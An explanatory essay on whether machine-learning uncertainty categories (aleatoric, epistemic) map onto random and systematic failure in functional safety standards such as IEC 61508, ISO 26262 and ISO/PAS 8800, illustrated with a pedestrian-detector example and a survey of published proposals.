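# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty as Counterparts of Random and Systematic Failure in Machine Learning

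## Failure categories in safety engineering and uncertainty categories in machine learning

Engineers classify failures of equipment that protects people, such as brakes, airbags or the shutdown valve of a chemical plant, as random or systematic. Machine learning researchers classify the uncertainty of a prediction as aleatoric or epistemic, depending roughly on whether it comes from chance or ignorance. Manufacturers of cars, aircraft and industrial machinery now want to put trained models into safety equipment, and the engineers who have to approve these models need to know how to classify their mistakes. If aleatoric uncertainty corresponded to random failure and epistemic uncertainty to systematic failure, engineers could use the estimates that machine learning researchers already produce directly in a safety assessment.

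### Random and systematic failure

The terms "random failure" and "systematic failure" belong to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The field's basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as corrosion or a cracked solder joint. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the definition and its notes, which explain how random failures can have a known rate. Manufactured parts differ slightly from one another, and different kinds of degradation progress at different speeds, so nobody can tell when a particular unit will break. Equipment made of many parts nevertheless fails "at predictable rates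 but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". ISO 26262, quoted in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), similarly defines a random hardware failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution.

A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate it. Repair without such a change usually leaves the cause in place. An engineer can also induce the failure by simulating its cause, which is not possible for a relay that will wear out at an unknown time. The causes that IEC 61508 lists are human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware, and in the writing of the software. For example, if a program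 divides by zero whenever two sensors report the same value, every copy will fail each time this happens, even on a new computer.

According to one of the notes, any failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic by definition, even when nobody could have predicted when they would occur. Ladkin warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what statisticians and probability theorists mean by the word.

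Industries define random failure differently. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, also includes human slips caused by stress, tiredness or inattention. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use the narrower definition, which is the relevant one for most of the equipment where trained models are now being installed.

### What each label obliges an engineer to do

For random failures the engineer has to produce a number. Hardware engineers count faults in units of "failures in time", where one unit is one fault in 10⁹ hours of operation, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. They normally treat the failure rate, written λ, as constant. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) includes this assumption, and it defines a failure rate for hardware elements only. With a constant rate, the probability that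 a component has failed by time *t* is

P(failed by *t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* while the product is small.

A component rated at 10 failures in time has λ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. Over 10,000 hours of driving, its chance of failure is about one in ten thousand. The constant rate is a simplification. It corresponds to the steady period of a component's life, according to *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring vehicle hardware.

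The engineer then combines the failure rates of all the components, usually with a fault tree (a diagram of which component failures together cause the dangerous event), and compares the result with the maximum rate allowed for the whole system. Each component gets a share of that maximum. If the total is too high, the engineer can use a better part or add a second channel that takes over when the main one breaks. The method does not require anyone to guarantee that a part will never fail.

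Instead of a target failure rate, systematic failures call for prescribed development practices: requirements reviews, coding rules, tests that exercise a given portion of the program, and assessment by people outside the project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes these measures as qualitative, "meaning non-statistical", and they become stricter as the function's integrity level rises. IEC 61508 does not use a rate for systematic failures because the events that lead to them are hard to predict, so the failures cannot be quantified accurately. A known systematic fault should also be corrected, whereas a known rate of hardware failure is acceptable if it stays within the allowed limit.

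Civil aviation follows the same division. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aircraft makers set numerical safety objectives and verify them for hardware items, while the prevailing guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probabilities and set a level of rigour in proportion to the severity of the consequences. The emphasis on practices is fairly recent. According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions existed only in hardware, and turned to systematic failures as software took over.

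### Probability of failure on demand and safety integrity levels

Some safety equipment works continuously, and engineers judge it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Other equipment acts only when needed, such as a shutdown valve that may do nothing for a year and then have to close within seconds. The natural measure for such equipment is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when next called on to act.

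IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For equipment that acts only rarely, each level has an upper limit on this probability:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | one failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | one in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | one in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | one in 10,000 |

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises to a dangerous level once a year and a valve is the only protection. An accident would happen about once every ten years with a valve that just meets the SIL 1 limit, and about once every ten thousand years with one that just meets the SIL 4 limit.

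A level also sets development practices, however, and these are in some tension with its number. *Integrity*, a chapter on how engineering standards use that word, quotes the relevant clauses of IEC 61508, which define safety integrity as a probability and require all causes of failure, including systematic ones, to count towards it. According to a further note, the systematic part "cannot usually be quantified", whereas the hardware part usually can. For software, then, the target still includes the number, but the evidence consists mostly of practices.

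It is still possible to give a deterministic program a probability of failure. The chance comes from the inputs. An operational profile states the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use, and once an engineer has one, the calculation is short. Pai writes it, for a model *f*, as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(*x*) · P(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs, and 1_f(*x*) equals 1 if the model's output for *x* is incorrect and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs for which the model's output is incorrect.

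Suppose a program fails on every demand that arrives in heavy fog and handles all others correctly. At a site where one demand in 2,000 arrives in heavy fog, its probability of failure on demand is 0.0005, which is within the SIL 3 limit. On a coast where the share is one in 50, the same program has a probability of 0.02, which is within the limit for SIL 1 only. This kind of failure probability depends on both the program and its surroundings, so *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) includes the operational profile among the factors that a reliability analysis should consider for the whole system.

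### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A trained model uses an input, such as a camera image, to predict an outcome, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for the given inputs no matter how much training data is added. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best model, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

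*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used introduction, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with two examples. The first is aleatoric: before a coin toss, even the best possible model can only give heads and tails a probability of one half each. The second is epistemic: someone who knows no Swahili may give the same probabilities to "head" and "tail" as the meaning of "kichwa", but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

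A pedestrian detector in a car faces both kinds of uncertainty. If a parked van hides all but a strip of dark cloth from the camera, the image could show a person or a coat on a railing. A model trained on unlimited similar images would learn precisely how often they show a person, but it still could not determine which case this is. This uncertainty is aleatoric, though it is irreducible only for this camera, since another sensor might detect what the camera cannot. The uncertainty is epistemic when a new kind of vehicle appears that was absent from the training data, perhaps a stand-up scooter with a cabin. The image may be perfectly sharp, but the detector has had no opportunity to learn whether such a shape is a pedestrian.

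The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same two problems in computer vision. The visual signal can be ambiguous, especially for distant objects, in low light, or in rain, fog and smoke, and gaps in the training data can cause a detector to make incorrect decisions. The report's remedy for a novel vehicle is to collect data on it, retrain the perception system and adapt the control system. These steps would not reveal a figure hidden behind a van.

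More exactly, each input *x* has a true distribution p(*y* | *x*) over the possible outcomes *y*. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains for someone who knows that distribution perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the gap between such perfect knowledge and the model in use, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide it into two parts. Model uncertainty is doubt about the chosen type of model, since even the best model of that type may fall short of the ideal predictor. Approximation uncertainty arises because training on limited data may produce a model that falls short of the best of its type. More data of the same kind helps reduce approximation uncertainty but does little to correct a badly chosen type of model.

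Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both describe a state of knowledge while the outcome is still open. A failure is an event, such as a detector missing a person at a crossing and the car not braking. Either can occur without the other. If the detector reports a 50% chance of a pedestrian behind a van, the car can slow down, and nothing has failed. A failure can also occur when the model reports little uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples from the image classifier EfficientNet, which incorrectly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore not the same thing as random failure, and matching the categories could show at most that a certain kind of uncertainty is associated with a certain kind of failure.

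### Random and systematic error in measurement

The words "random" and "systematic" also have a much older use in measurement science, which is easy to confuse with the other two. If someone weighs the same bag of flour ten times on a sensitive scale, the readings will scatter by a gram or so, which is random error. If nobody set the scale to zero, all ten readings may also be 20 grams too high, which is systematic error. Averaging the ten readings cuts the random error of the result to about a third but leaves the 20-gram offset unchanged.

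Neither random nor systematic measurement error is a failure in the sense of IEC 61508. A scale whose readings vary within its tolerance is working as intended. Random error also does not correspond exactly to aleatoric uncertainty. Taking more readings makes their average more precise, but each new reading remains as hard to predict as the first.

Metrologists (measurement specialists) also distinguish type A from type B uncertainty, terms from their standard handbook, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. In *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024) present type A as the contribution of random deviations, calculated from a series of measurements, and type B as the contribution of systematic influences such as the equipment and the environment. This reading is convenient but loose, because the handbook defines the two types by how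 the uncertainty is evaluated. Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated readings, and type B uses any other source of information. A manufacturer's figure for the scatter of an instrument would therefore count as type B, although it concerns a random effect.

People who work with these standards every day can confuse the meanings of the terms. On a system-safety mailing list, a correspondent described systematic error as the result of measuring some analogue of the quantity of interest, and Ladkin replied that IEC 61508 uses its terms differently.

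Synonyms used in machine learning add to the confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman introduce aleatoric uncertainty as "aka statistical" and epistemic uncertainty as "aka systematic". A safety engineer who reads that a model has high systematic uncertainty will naturally think of systematic failure, and can easily go on to pair aleatoric uncertainty with random failure. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "systematic" to mean a lack of knowledge about the best model, whereas a systematic failure has a deterministic cause that only a design change can remove. Any connection between the two needs a separate argument.

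### Which rules apply to a trained network?

A trained neural network with fixed parameters is deterministic software, so it always returns the same answer for the same image. Pai concludes that its responses are "systematic in being correct or incorrect". IEC 61508 classifies every failure as either random or systematic, so the network's errors can only be systematic failures unless the hardware has failed. Engineers should then rely on development practices and look for a cause to remove.

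Those practices suit programs that somebody wrote to a specification. According to ISO/IEC's report, functions based on machine learning depend less on a specification and more on the data developers derive them from. Their errors also look much more like hardware failures. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 200 people in a test of 10,000 images drawn according to the operational profile. It will miss about 200 again on another 10,000 images drawn the same way, and no one involved expects the number to reach zero.

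Sources disagree on how to use such a rate. Pai treats it as a quantity that engineers can budget. In a worked example, a network on board a taxiing aircraft looks for no-entry signs, and Pai limits the component containing it to 0.0002 failures per flight, a figure derived from the safety objective for the whole braking and alerting system. Pai expects aviation rules to require such a figure in addition to the usual development rigour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the approach, arguing that software failures are systematic and that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the underlying design problems. The paper also appeals to the non-deterministic behaviour of machine learning models, which is less convincing for a network with fixed parameters, where the variation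 comes from the inputs. Its point about design problems does not depend on that argument, since engineers cannot tell from a 2% rate why the detector missed those 200 people.

The standards have not settled the question either. ISO/IEC's report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into class II or III. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. BSI, the British standards body, says the new edition's draft scope covers class I software, and class II software in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Meanwhile, the engineer responsible for the pedestrian detector has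 to decide whether to enter its 2% in a failure budget, as for a relay, or to treat each of the 200 misses as a design fault to find and remove.

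## Published proposals for classifying the errors of trained models

Researchers and standards committees have proposed different ways to classify the errors of trained models. Some treat a network's errors like hardware failures, some divide the error rate by cause, and the committees for road vehicles have created a separate category. None of these proposals simply pairs aleatoric uncertainty with random failure and epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure.

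### Pseudo-random failure

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), argue that deep neural networks show a form of random failure even though they are software. The two engineers, from the German car industry, were looking for a use in safety engineering for uncertainty estimates, which could warn during a drive that a detector may be wrong. Engineers mostly use runtime warnings of this kind against random hardware failures. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore had to explain why the same method would suit software, whose failures count as systematic. Their argument for what they call pseudo-randomness runs as follows:

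1. A piece of hardware can work on one occasion and fail on another in what looks like the same situation. The two situations are never exactly alike, but nobody can know the state of every atom, so engineers cannot tell them apart and call the failure random.
2. A network can detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another where the figure has moved slightly. The images differ, but engineers cannot foresee how the network will react to the difference. With a conventional program they could work it out from the rules.
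3. Incomplete knowledge of an event calls for the same reasoning as uncertainty about a future event, a principle that Aravantinos and Schlicht take from a textbook on risk assessment.
4. Engineers may therefore handle a network's errors with the tools for random hardware failure.

In this argument, "random" means that somebody lacks knowledge, so epistemic uncertainty corresponds to random failure instead of systematic failure.

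The ignorance Aravantinos and Schlicht describe is engineers' inability to predict what a finished network will do with a particular image. This is not quite epistemic uncertainty in the machine learning sense either, because it is not about which model is best. A perfect method of explaining networks would end this ignorance without correcting any errors, and Aravantinos and Schlicht accept that their analogy holds only until such a method exists.

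Networks also differ from hardware in practice, as Aravantinos and Schlicht concede when they discuss how to check uncertainty estimates. A laboratory can switch a thousand relays and count the failures, but repeated runs of a network on one image all give the same answer, so they produce no distribution. Developers can instead compare the answers of several different networks, but this offers no guarantee, because the answers still come from the networks and not from the world. The pseudo-randomness argument explains why engineers cannot predict individual errors, but it does not give them a probability, which requires something that really varies from one trial to the next.

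### Deterministic faults and random inputs

Software reliability specialists had identified such a source of variation long before neural networks were used in safety equipment. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and John Rushby argued that deterministic faults have a meaningful failure rate because inputs arrive at random. On this view, "systematic" describes the mechanism of a fault rather than the sequence of failures in use, since nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive.

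The mathematics is close to that of a relay. If *p* is the total probability of the inputs on which a program fails, and each demand is an independent draw from the same operational profile, then

P(at least one failure in *n* demands) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The program that fails only in heavy fog has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands at the site where *p*, the probability of failure per demand, is 0.0005. This probability does not depend on ignorance of the program, because an engineer who knew every input that makes it fail would still not know when fog will occur.

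The failure rate per hour also depends on how often demands arrive. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where it has to recognise about one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same network fails 0.001 times per hour.

Littlewood and Rushby also used the words "aleatory" and "epistemic", but they drew the distinction differently from machine learning researchers. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), aleatory uncertainty concerns whether a system will fail on a randomly selected demand, and epistemic uncertainty concerns the true probability of failure. For the pedestrian detector, the 2% miss rate from the test would express aleatory uncertainty, and doubt about whether the true rate is nearer 1.7% or 2.3% would be epistemic.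 The 2% includes misses that more training data would have prevented. An ordinary programming fault, the standard example of a systematic cause, also produces aleatory uncertainty in this sense.

The main objection is that engineers should fix a reproducible failure rather than count it. Aravantinos and Schlicht write that once a systematic failure has appeared, "there is zero acceptable reason for not fixing it". After the repair, the measured failure rate no longer describes the program. In their account, this is why the standards prescribe development practices for software and don't require an estimate of its failure rate.

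The objection is convincing for the program that divides by zero, because a programmer can add a check without changing anything else, but it is weaker for a network. Developers can add the 200 missed images to the training data, but retraining also changes the network's behaviour on other images, so the new version may detect all 200 people and miss 150 others. ISO/IEC write in their technical report that data added to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another, and that nobody can test the effect of each addition separately.

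Developers still have reason to look for common causes. If 80 of the 200 missed people were in wheelchairs, the training data probably lacked people in wheelchairs, and reporting only the 2% rate would have hidden a correctable fault. Counting makes most sense for the errors that remain after such a search.

### Counting misclassifications as random failures

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose counting misclassification against the budget for dangerous random failures. They regard most machine learning models as statistical models, like a line fitted through points. Such a model is built from a sample of data, so its parameters have some spread and some of its decisions will be wrong. An assessor would analyse the model, reserve a share of the random-failure budget for it, and then treat it like any other mathematical model, except that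 its behaviour is probabilistic.

The proposal depends on knowing the error probability well. A single misclassified training example can indicate a whole region of similar inputs that the model will also get wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore require either completely correct classification of the training data or a good calculation of the error probability. Operating experience could be used instead, but collecting enough of it is slow. They cite a scheme in which SIL 1 requires 3 million failure-free hours and SIL 4 requires 300 million, which would take a single device about 340 and 34,000 years. A fleet could collect the hours faster, but only if all its members work in similar environments.

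Braband and Schäbe assign only some problems to the random budget. They ask whether the chosen type of model can represent the true relation, whether the training data are representative and whether anyone can detect outliers. They warn that without good answers, the model may have systematic flaws. A badly chosen type of model therefore counts as systematic, while the spread from a limited training sample counts as random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call both epistemic, so this proposal divides epistemic uncertainty between systematic and random failure.

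The current edition of IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry concerns artificial intelligence that corrects faults in a control system while it is running, not a trained model that carries out the control function itself. According to ISO/IEC, the entry is under review for future editions.

Delseny and colleagues want software standards, which address only systematic failures, to cover random errors as well. A trained model's specification would then include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does.

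Their reasoning, in a chapter they describe as work in progress, is weaker than their conclusion. They start from random and systematic measurement errors, then quote ISO 26262's definitions with "error" in place of "failure". A footnote justifies this substitution as consistent terminology, but the substitution merges two meanings that are better kept separate. They also call all machine learning inherently stochastic, partly because results vary with the training data, although a trained network no longer varies in this way. The random-inputs argument supports the same conclusion without these steps.

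Delseny and colleagues are more useful on the question of when the error rate matters. They compare it with the risk that the whole system may carry:

- If the model's error rate is much higher than the acceptable risk, stricter programming practices will not help, and the system needs a separate protection that catches the model's errors.
- If the two are of similar size, engineers have to control programming faults and model errors together.
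- If the error rate is much lower, programming faults dominate and the existing standards are enough.

The pedestrian detector with its 2% would be well within the first group if its target were 0.0001 failures per demand. Braband and Schäbe also recommend separate protection to avoid an extensive assessment. A simple conventional system with the necessary SIL would check every dangerous decision and block the harmful ones.

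### Splitting the error rate into three parts

Entering the whole error rate in a budget leaves open where the errors come from. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, divide the rate by origin. They begin with the same sum over inputs that Pai uses and equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. If *G* is this error rate, *G*_best the lowest rate that any network of the same architecture could reach, and *G*\* the Bayes error (the lowest rate any classifier could reach with the given inputs), then

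*G* = (*G* − *G*_best) + (*G*_best − *G*\*) + *G*\*

Bensalem and colleagues attribute two parts of a trained network's error, the estimation error and the approximation error, to epistemic uncertainty, and a third part, the Bayes error, to aleatoric uncertainty. The estimation error is how far the trained network falls short of the best network of its architecture, and developers reduce it through better training. The approximation error is how far that best network falls short of the best possible classifier, and developers reduce it by choosing another architecture, for example one with more layers. No amount of training can remove the Bayes error.

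Suppose the pedestrian detector has an error rate of 2%, the best network of its architecture would reach 1.2%, and the best possible classifier for the same camera images would reach 0.5%. The estimation error is then 0.8 percentage points, the approximation error 0.7 and the Bayes error 0.5. The estimation and approximation errors, which together make up three quarters of the error rate, would come from epistemic uncertainty.

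The names are easy to confuse with those of Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Their "approximation uncertainty" corresponds to the estimation error here, and their "model uncertainty" corresponds to the approximation error.

All three parts count towards the probability of failure on demand, so the split does not justify entering aleatoric errors in the budget and dealing with epistemic ones by other means. It sorts errors by what would reduce them and does not determine which are random and which are systematic failures.

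Bensalem and colleagues define the error rate with a ground truth function, which gives exactly one correct answer for each input. A classifier identical to that function would never be wrong, so the Bayes error would be zero. Yet they say the Bayes error is above zero when the true labels are not deterministic, as when two people label the same image differently. The formula works if each input instead has a probability distribution over outcomes and the sum covers those outcomes as well as the inputs.

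Two of their remarks make the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less firm than it appears in the formula. They say that better data collection can lower the Bayes error, although training cannot. They also list shifts in the data after deployment among the possible sources of aleatoric uncertainty. A new kind of vehicle on the road would be such a shift, but the resulting uncertainty is epistemic by the usual definition, because more data would remove it.

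In practice, an engineer can estimate the total error rate but not its parts. Delseny and colleagues explain that calculating the distance between a model and the best possible predictor requires the exact distribution of inputs and outcomes, and developers have only samples from it. The figures of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 in the example would therefore be unknown. Bensalem and colleagues say the ultimate goal is to reduce all three errors to zero, especially for safety-critical applications, but they doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

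Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at IBM, treats epistemic uncertainty as separate from the error rate. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is an expected value. Delseny and colleagues write a measure of this kind as E[*L*(*X*, *h*(*X*), *Y*)], where *L* is the harm done when the model predicts *h*(*X*) in situation *X* and the outcome is *Y*. *L* would be much larger for a missed pedestrian than for a false alarm that makes the car brake.

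An expected value is reliable only if the distribution used to calculate it is, and developers may not know how often each situation occurs or whether some are missing from their data. Varshney therefore treats this lack of knowledge as a separate danger. A developer would have to lower the expected harm and also find out whether the calculation applies to the road where the car will drive. This resembles the division between a numerical budget and development practices, but Varshney's risk category still includes deterministic errors that would count as systematic under IEC 61508.

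Two errors of the pedestrian detector illustrate the disagreement between the proposals. The detector misses the person behind the parked van, and it fails to recognise the kind of scooter that was absent from the training data.

| Proposal | Person mostly hidden by a van | New kind of scooter |
|---|---|---|
| Aravantinos and Schlicht | Like a random hardware failure | Like a random hardware failure |
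| Braband and Schäbe | Part of the random-failure budget | Possible systematic flaw, since the training data were not representative |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Bayes error, aleatoric | Epistemic if better training would have prevented it, aleatoric if it counts as a shift after deployment |
| Varshney | Risk | Epistemic uncertainty |

### Functional insufficiency as a third category

The committees that write standards for road vehicles have avoided classifying such errors as random or systematic. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. Bensalem and colleagues attribute these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which result from performance limitations or from an incomplete or improper specification. When the detector misses the person behind the van, the camera and processor work and the program runs as its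 developers wrote it, but the function is not good enough for the situation.

Delseny and colleagues present ISO 21448 as a complement to ISO 26262, which covers design errors and random errors. ISO 21448 covers a function's inability to comprehend a situation correctly and operate safely, and it explicitly includes functions based on machine learning. It permits situations for which the developers had no training data if the developers follow a process to reduce such situations and their effect on safety.

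This process can be quantitative, as in the standard's example of an automatic emergency braking system that might brake wrongly and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers first use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. The hazardous event has to be less probable than that, and they use this threshold to calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need at each speed limit. They repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

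ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the approach to AI systems in vehicles. It has a clause on classes of root causes and another on restricting the occurrence of "AI output insufficiencies". Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025) applies the categories to a network that recognises traffic signs. The example covers errors caused by functional insufficiencies of the network. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware failures and what ISO/PAS 8800 calls classic systematic faults, so a stop sign missed by the network on a working computer falls into neither category.

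The new category nevertheless carries obligations from both of the old ones. In Hawkins's example, a safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If that number were one, and the car passed 500 stop signs over that distance, the network and the components that use its output could together miss one sign in 500. Engineers then derive the requirement that the network detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the video frames where the sign is within 80 metres.

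ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to search for causes. They must trace each refined safety requirement either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from the vehicle's safety analysis, or to the factors and root causes behind an insufficiency and the conditions that trigger it. They must report insufficiencies they cannot remove to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then add other protection.

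Putting these errors in a separate category does not make it safe to calculate their probability as if they were random hardware failures. If a network misses a sign in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the sign in three given frames in a row about once in 8,000 cases. But if a branch covers half the sign, it is still there in the next frame, so the network is more likely to miss the sign again. Such shared causes are normal when a camera photographs the same sign many times a second. Hardware engineers face the same problem when two channels share a cause of failure.

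Outside road vehicles, ISO/IEC come close to recognising a third category but do not name one. They describe AI models as often deterministic but with outputs that seem probabilistic, and say that complex environments lead to "a new type of uncertainty" beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. They measure this uncertainty statistically. For a given distribution of inputs, a test can provide a confidence interval on the maximum error but not a hard upper bound, and the result holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use.

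ISO/IEC cite Braband and Schäbe and adopt their assessment steps, except the one that reserves part of the random-failure budget. The assessor still analyses the model and treats it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. Elsewhere in the report, they say that when absolute proof is impossible for a core function, engineers derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system. A trained model can therefore have a target failure rate without anyone specifying which budget it comes from.

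ISO/IEC suggest including rare but harmful events more often in the input data, in proportion to their risk. This gives developers more chances to find dangerous errors, but the error rate on such a test is no longer the probability of failure on demand. If one test case in ten showed heavy fog, the program that fails only in fog would have an error rate of 10%, compared with 0.05% at a site where one demand in 2,000 arrives in fog. An engineer therefore has to weight the results by the operational profile before entering them in any budget.

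Both traditions also use the term "fault model" for a simplified list of the faults that an analysis should consider. Aravantinos and Schlicht list what can go wrong in the output, such as a missed pedestrian, a car mistaken for a pedestrian or a wrong orientation. They then measure diagnostic coverage, the share of these faults that a monitor detects. ISO/IEC includes the data sets, the model and the learning process among the aspects relevant to a fault model. Engineers can use a list of output faults to count and detect errors, and a list based on the development process to help remove the causes.

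In an annex, ISO/IEC assess which of the software techniques in the current IEC 61508 suit AI technology. Coding standards suit the software libraries that run a network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. Probabilistic testing, which IEC 61508 listed in 2010, is applicable. It requires a target probability, a test set for measuring the actual probability, and a systematic specification of what the test set should contain.

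## Does irreducible noise correspond to random failure?

A short argument supports matching aleatoric uncertainty with random failure:

1. No amount of training can remove aleatoric error.
2. No change of design can remove random hardware failure. Engineers can only keep its rate below a limit.
3. Engineers should therefore treat aleatoric error as random failure and budget for it in the same way.

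The first premise follows from the definition of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is true of ordinary components, since even a better or duplicated relay can still fail. But both premises depend on what the engineer can change.

### A classifier with nothing left to learn

Braband and Schäbe describe a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. The readings for each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean m_L and spread σ_L for left objects, and m_R and σ_R for right objects. The spread is the standard deviation. The system answers "left" if the reading is at or below a threshold *z*, and "right" otherwise. Its two error probabilities are

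P("right" for a left object) = 1 − Φ((*z* − m_L) / σ_L)

P("left" for a right object) = Φ((*z* − m_R) / σ_R)

where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 is below *a*.

Suppose the left readings have mean 0, the right readings have mean 4, both have spread 1, and the threshold is 2. The system then misclassifies 2.28% of left objects and 2.28% of right objects. More training examples would not change these figures, since the means and spreads are already known. If the two groups are equally common, no other rule that uses this reading makes fewer mistakes, so 2.28% is also the Bayes error and all of the error is aleatoric. Moving the threshold to 3, for example, would reduce the errors on left objects to 0.13% but increase those on right objects to 15.9%.

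Now suppose the engineer changes only the input, without training anything, so that the system uses the average of four independent readings of each object. The spread of the average is 1/√4 = 0.5, so the threshold is four spreads from each mean instead of two. The error rate falls from one object in 44 to about one in 32,000, or 0.003%. If every demand involves a left object and misclassifying it is dangerous, this moves the system from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 4 range.

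This improvement requires the noise to differ from one reading to the next. If all of the variance came from differences between objects, four readings of the same object would be identical, and the error would stay at 2.28%. If half came from the objects and half from the sensor, averaging four readings would reduce the error only to about 0.57%.

In that situation, a different kind of measurement may help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the model receives one feature and separate completely when it receives a second. Adding features therefore tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but it also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

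"Irreducible" in the first premise thus means irreducible with these inputs. This is awkward for the argument, because adding a sensor is a design change, and one mark of a systematic failure under IEC 61508 is that only a design change can eliminate it. But the same is partly true of hardware. An engineer can replace a relay with another type of switch, but the new switch has its own failure rate, just as a new sensor has its own noise.

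### Who decides what is irreducible?

Structural engineers discussed this problem before it became important in machine learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They find the distinction useful because it shows which uncertainties could be reduced. On this definition, the scatter in the classifier's readings could be aleatory for an engineer who must work with one reading and epistemic for a colleague who can take three more.

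Even for a coin toss, the standard example of chance, whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. The uncertainty would then change from aleatoric to epistemic.

If the label depends on what a modeller foresees, two assessors could put the same error in different failure categories and demand different work from the developer. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) offer a firmer basis for the label in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure, such as variation in its materials and loads, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. But they acknowledge that engineers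 estimate the random part from limited data. Wind is random, for example, but engineers model wind loads from historical records, and the models improve as the records grow.

In a calculation by Li and colleagues, a structure's strength has mean 50 and spread 10, the load on it has mean 20 and spread 4, and the probability of failure is about 0.0027. This figure is accurate only if all four parameters are. If the mean strength were 48, the probability would be about 0.0047. The classifier's 2.28% likewise depends on knowing the means and spreads.

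The two views are compatible once the inputs are fixed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(*Y* | *x*), the variance of the outcome *Y* when the inputs have the value *x*, and calls all other uncertainty epistemic. This variance is a fact about the world, but an engineer chooses which variance is relevant by choosing the inputs.

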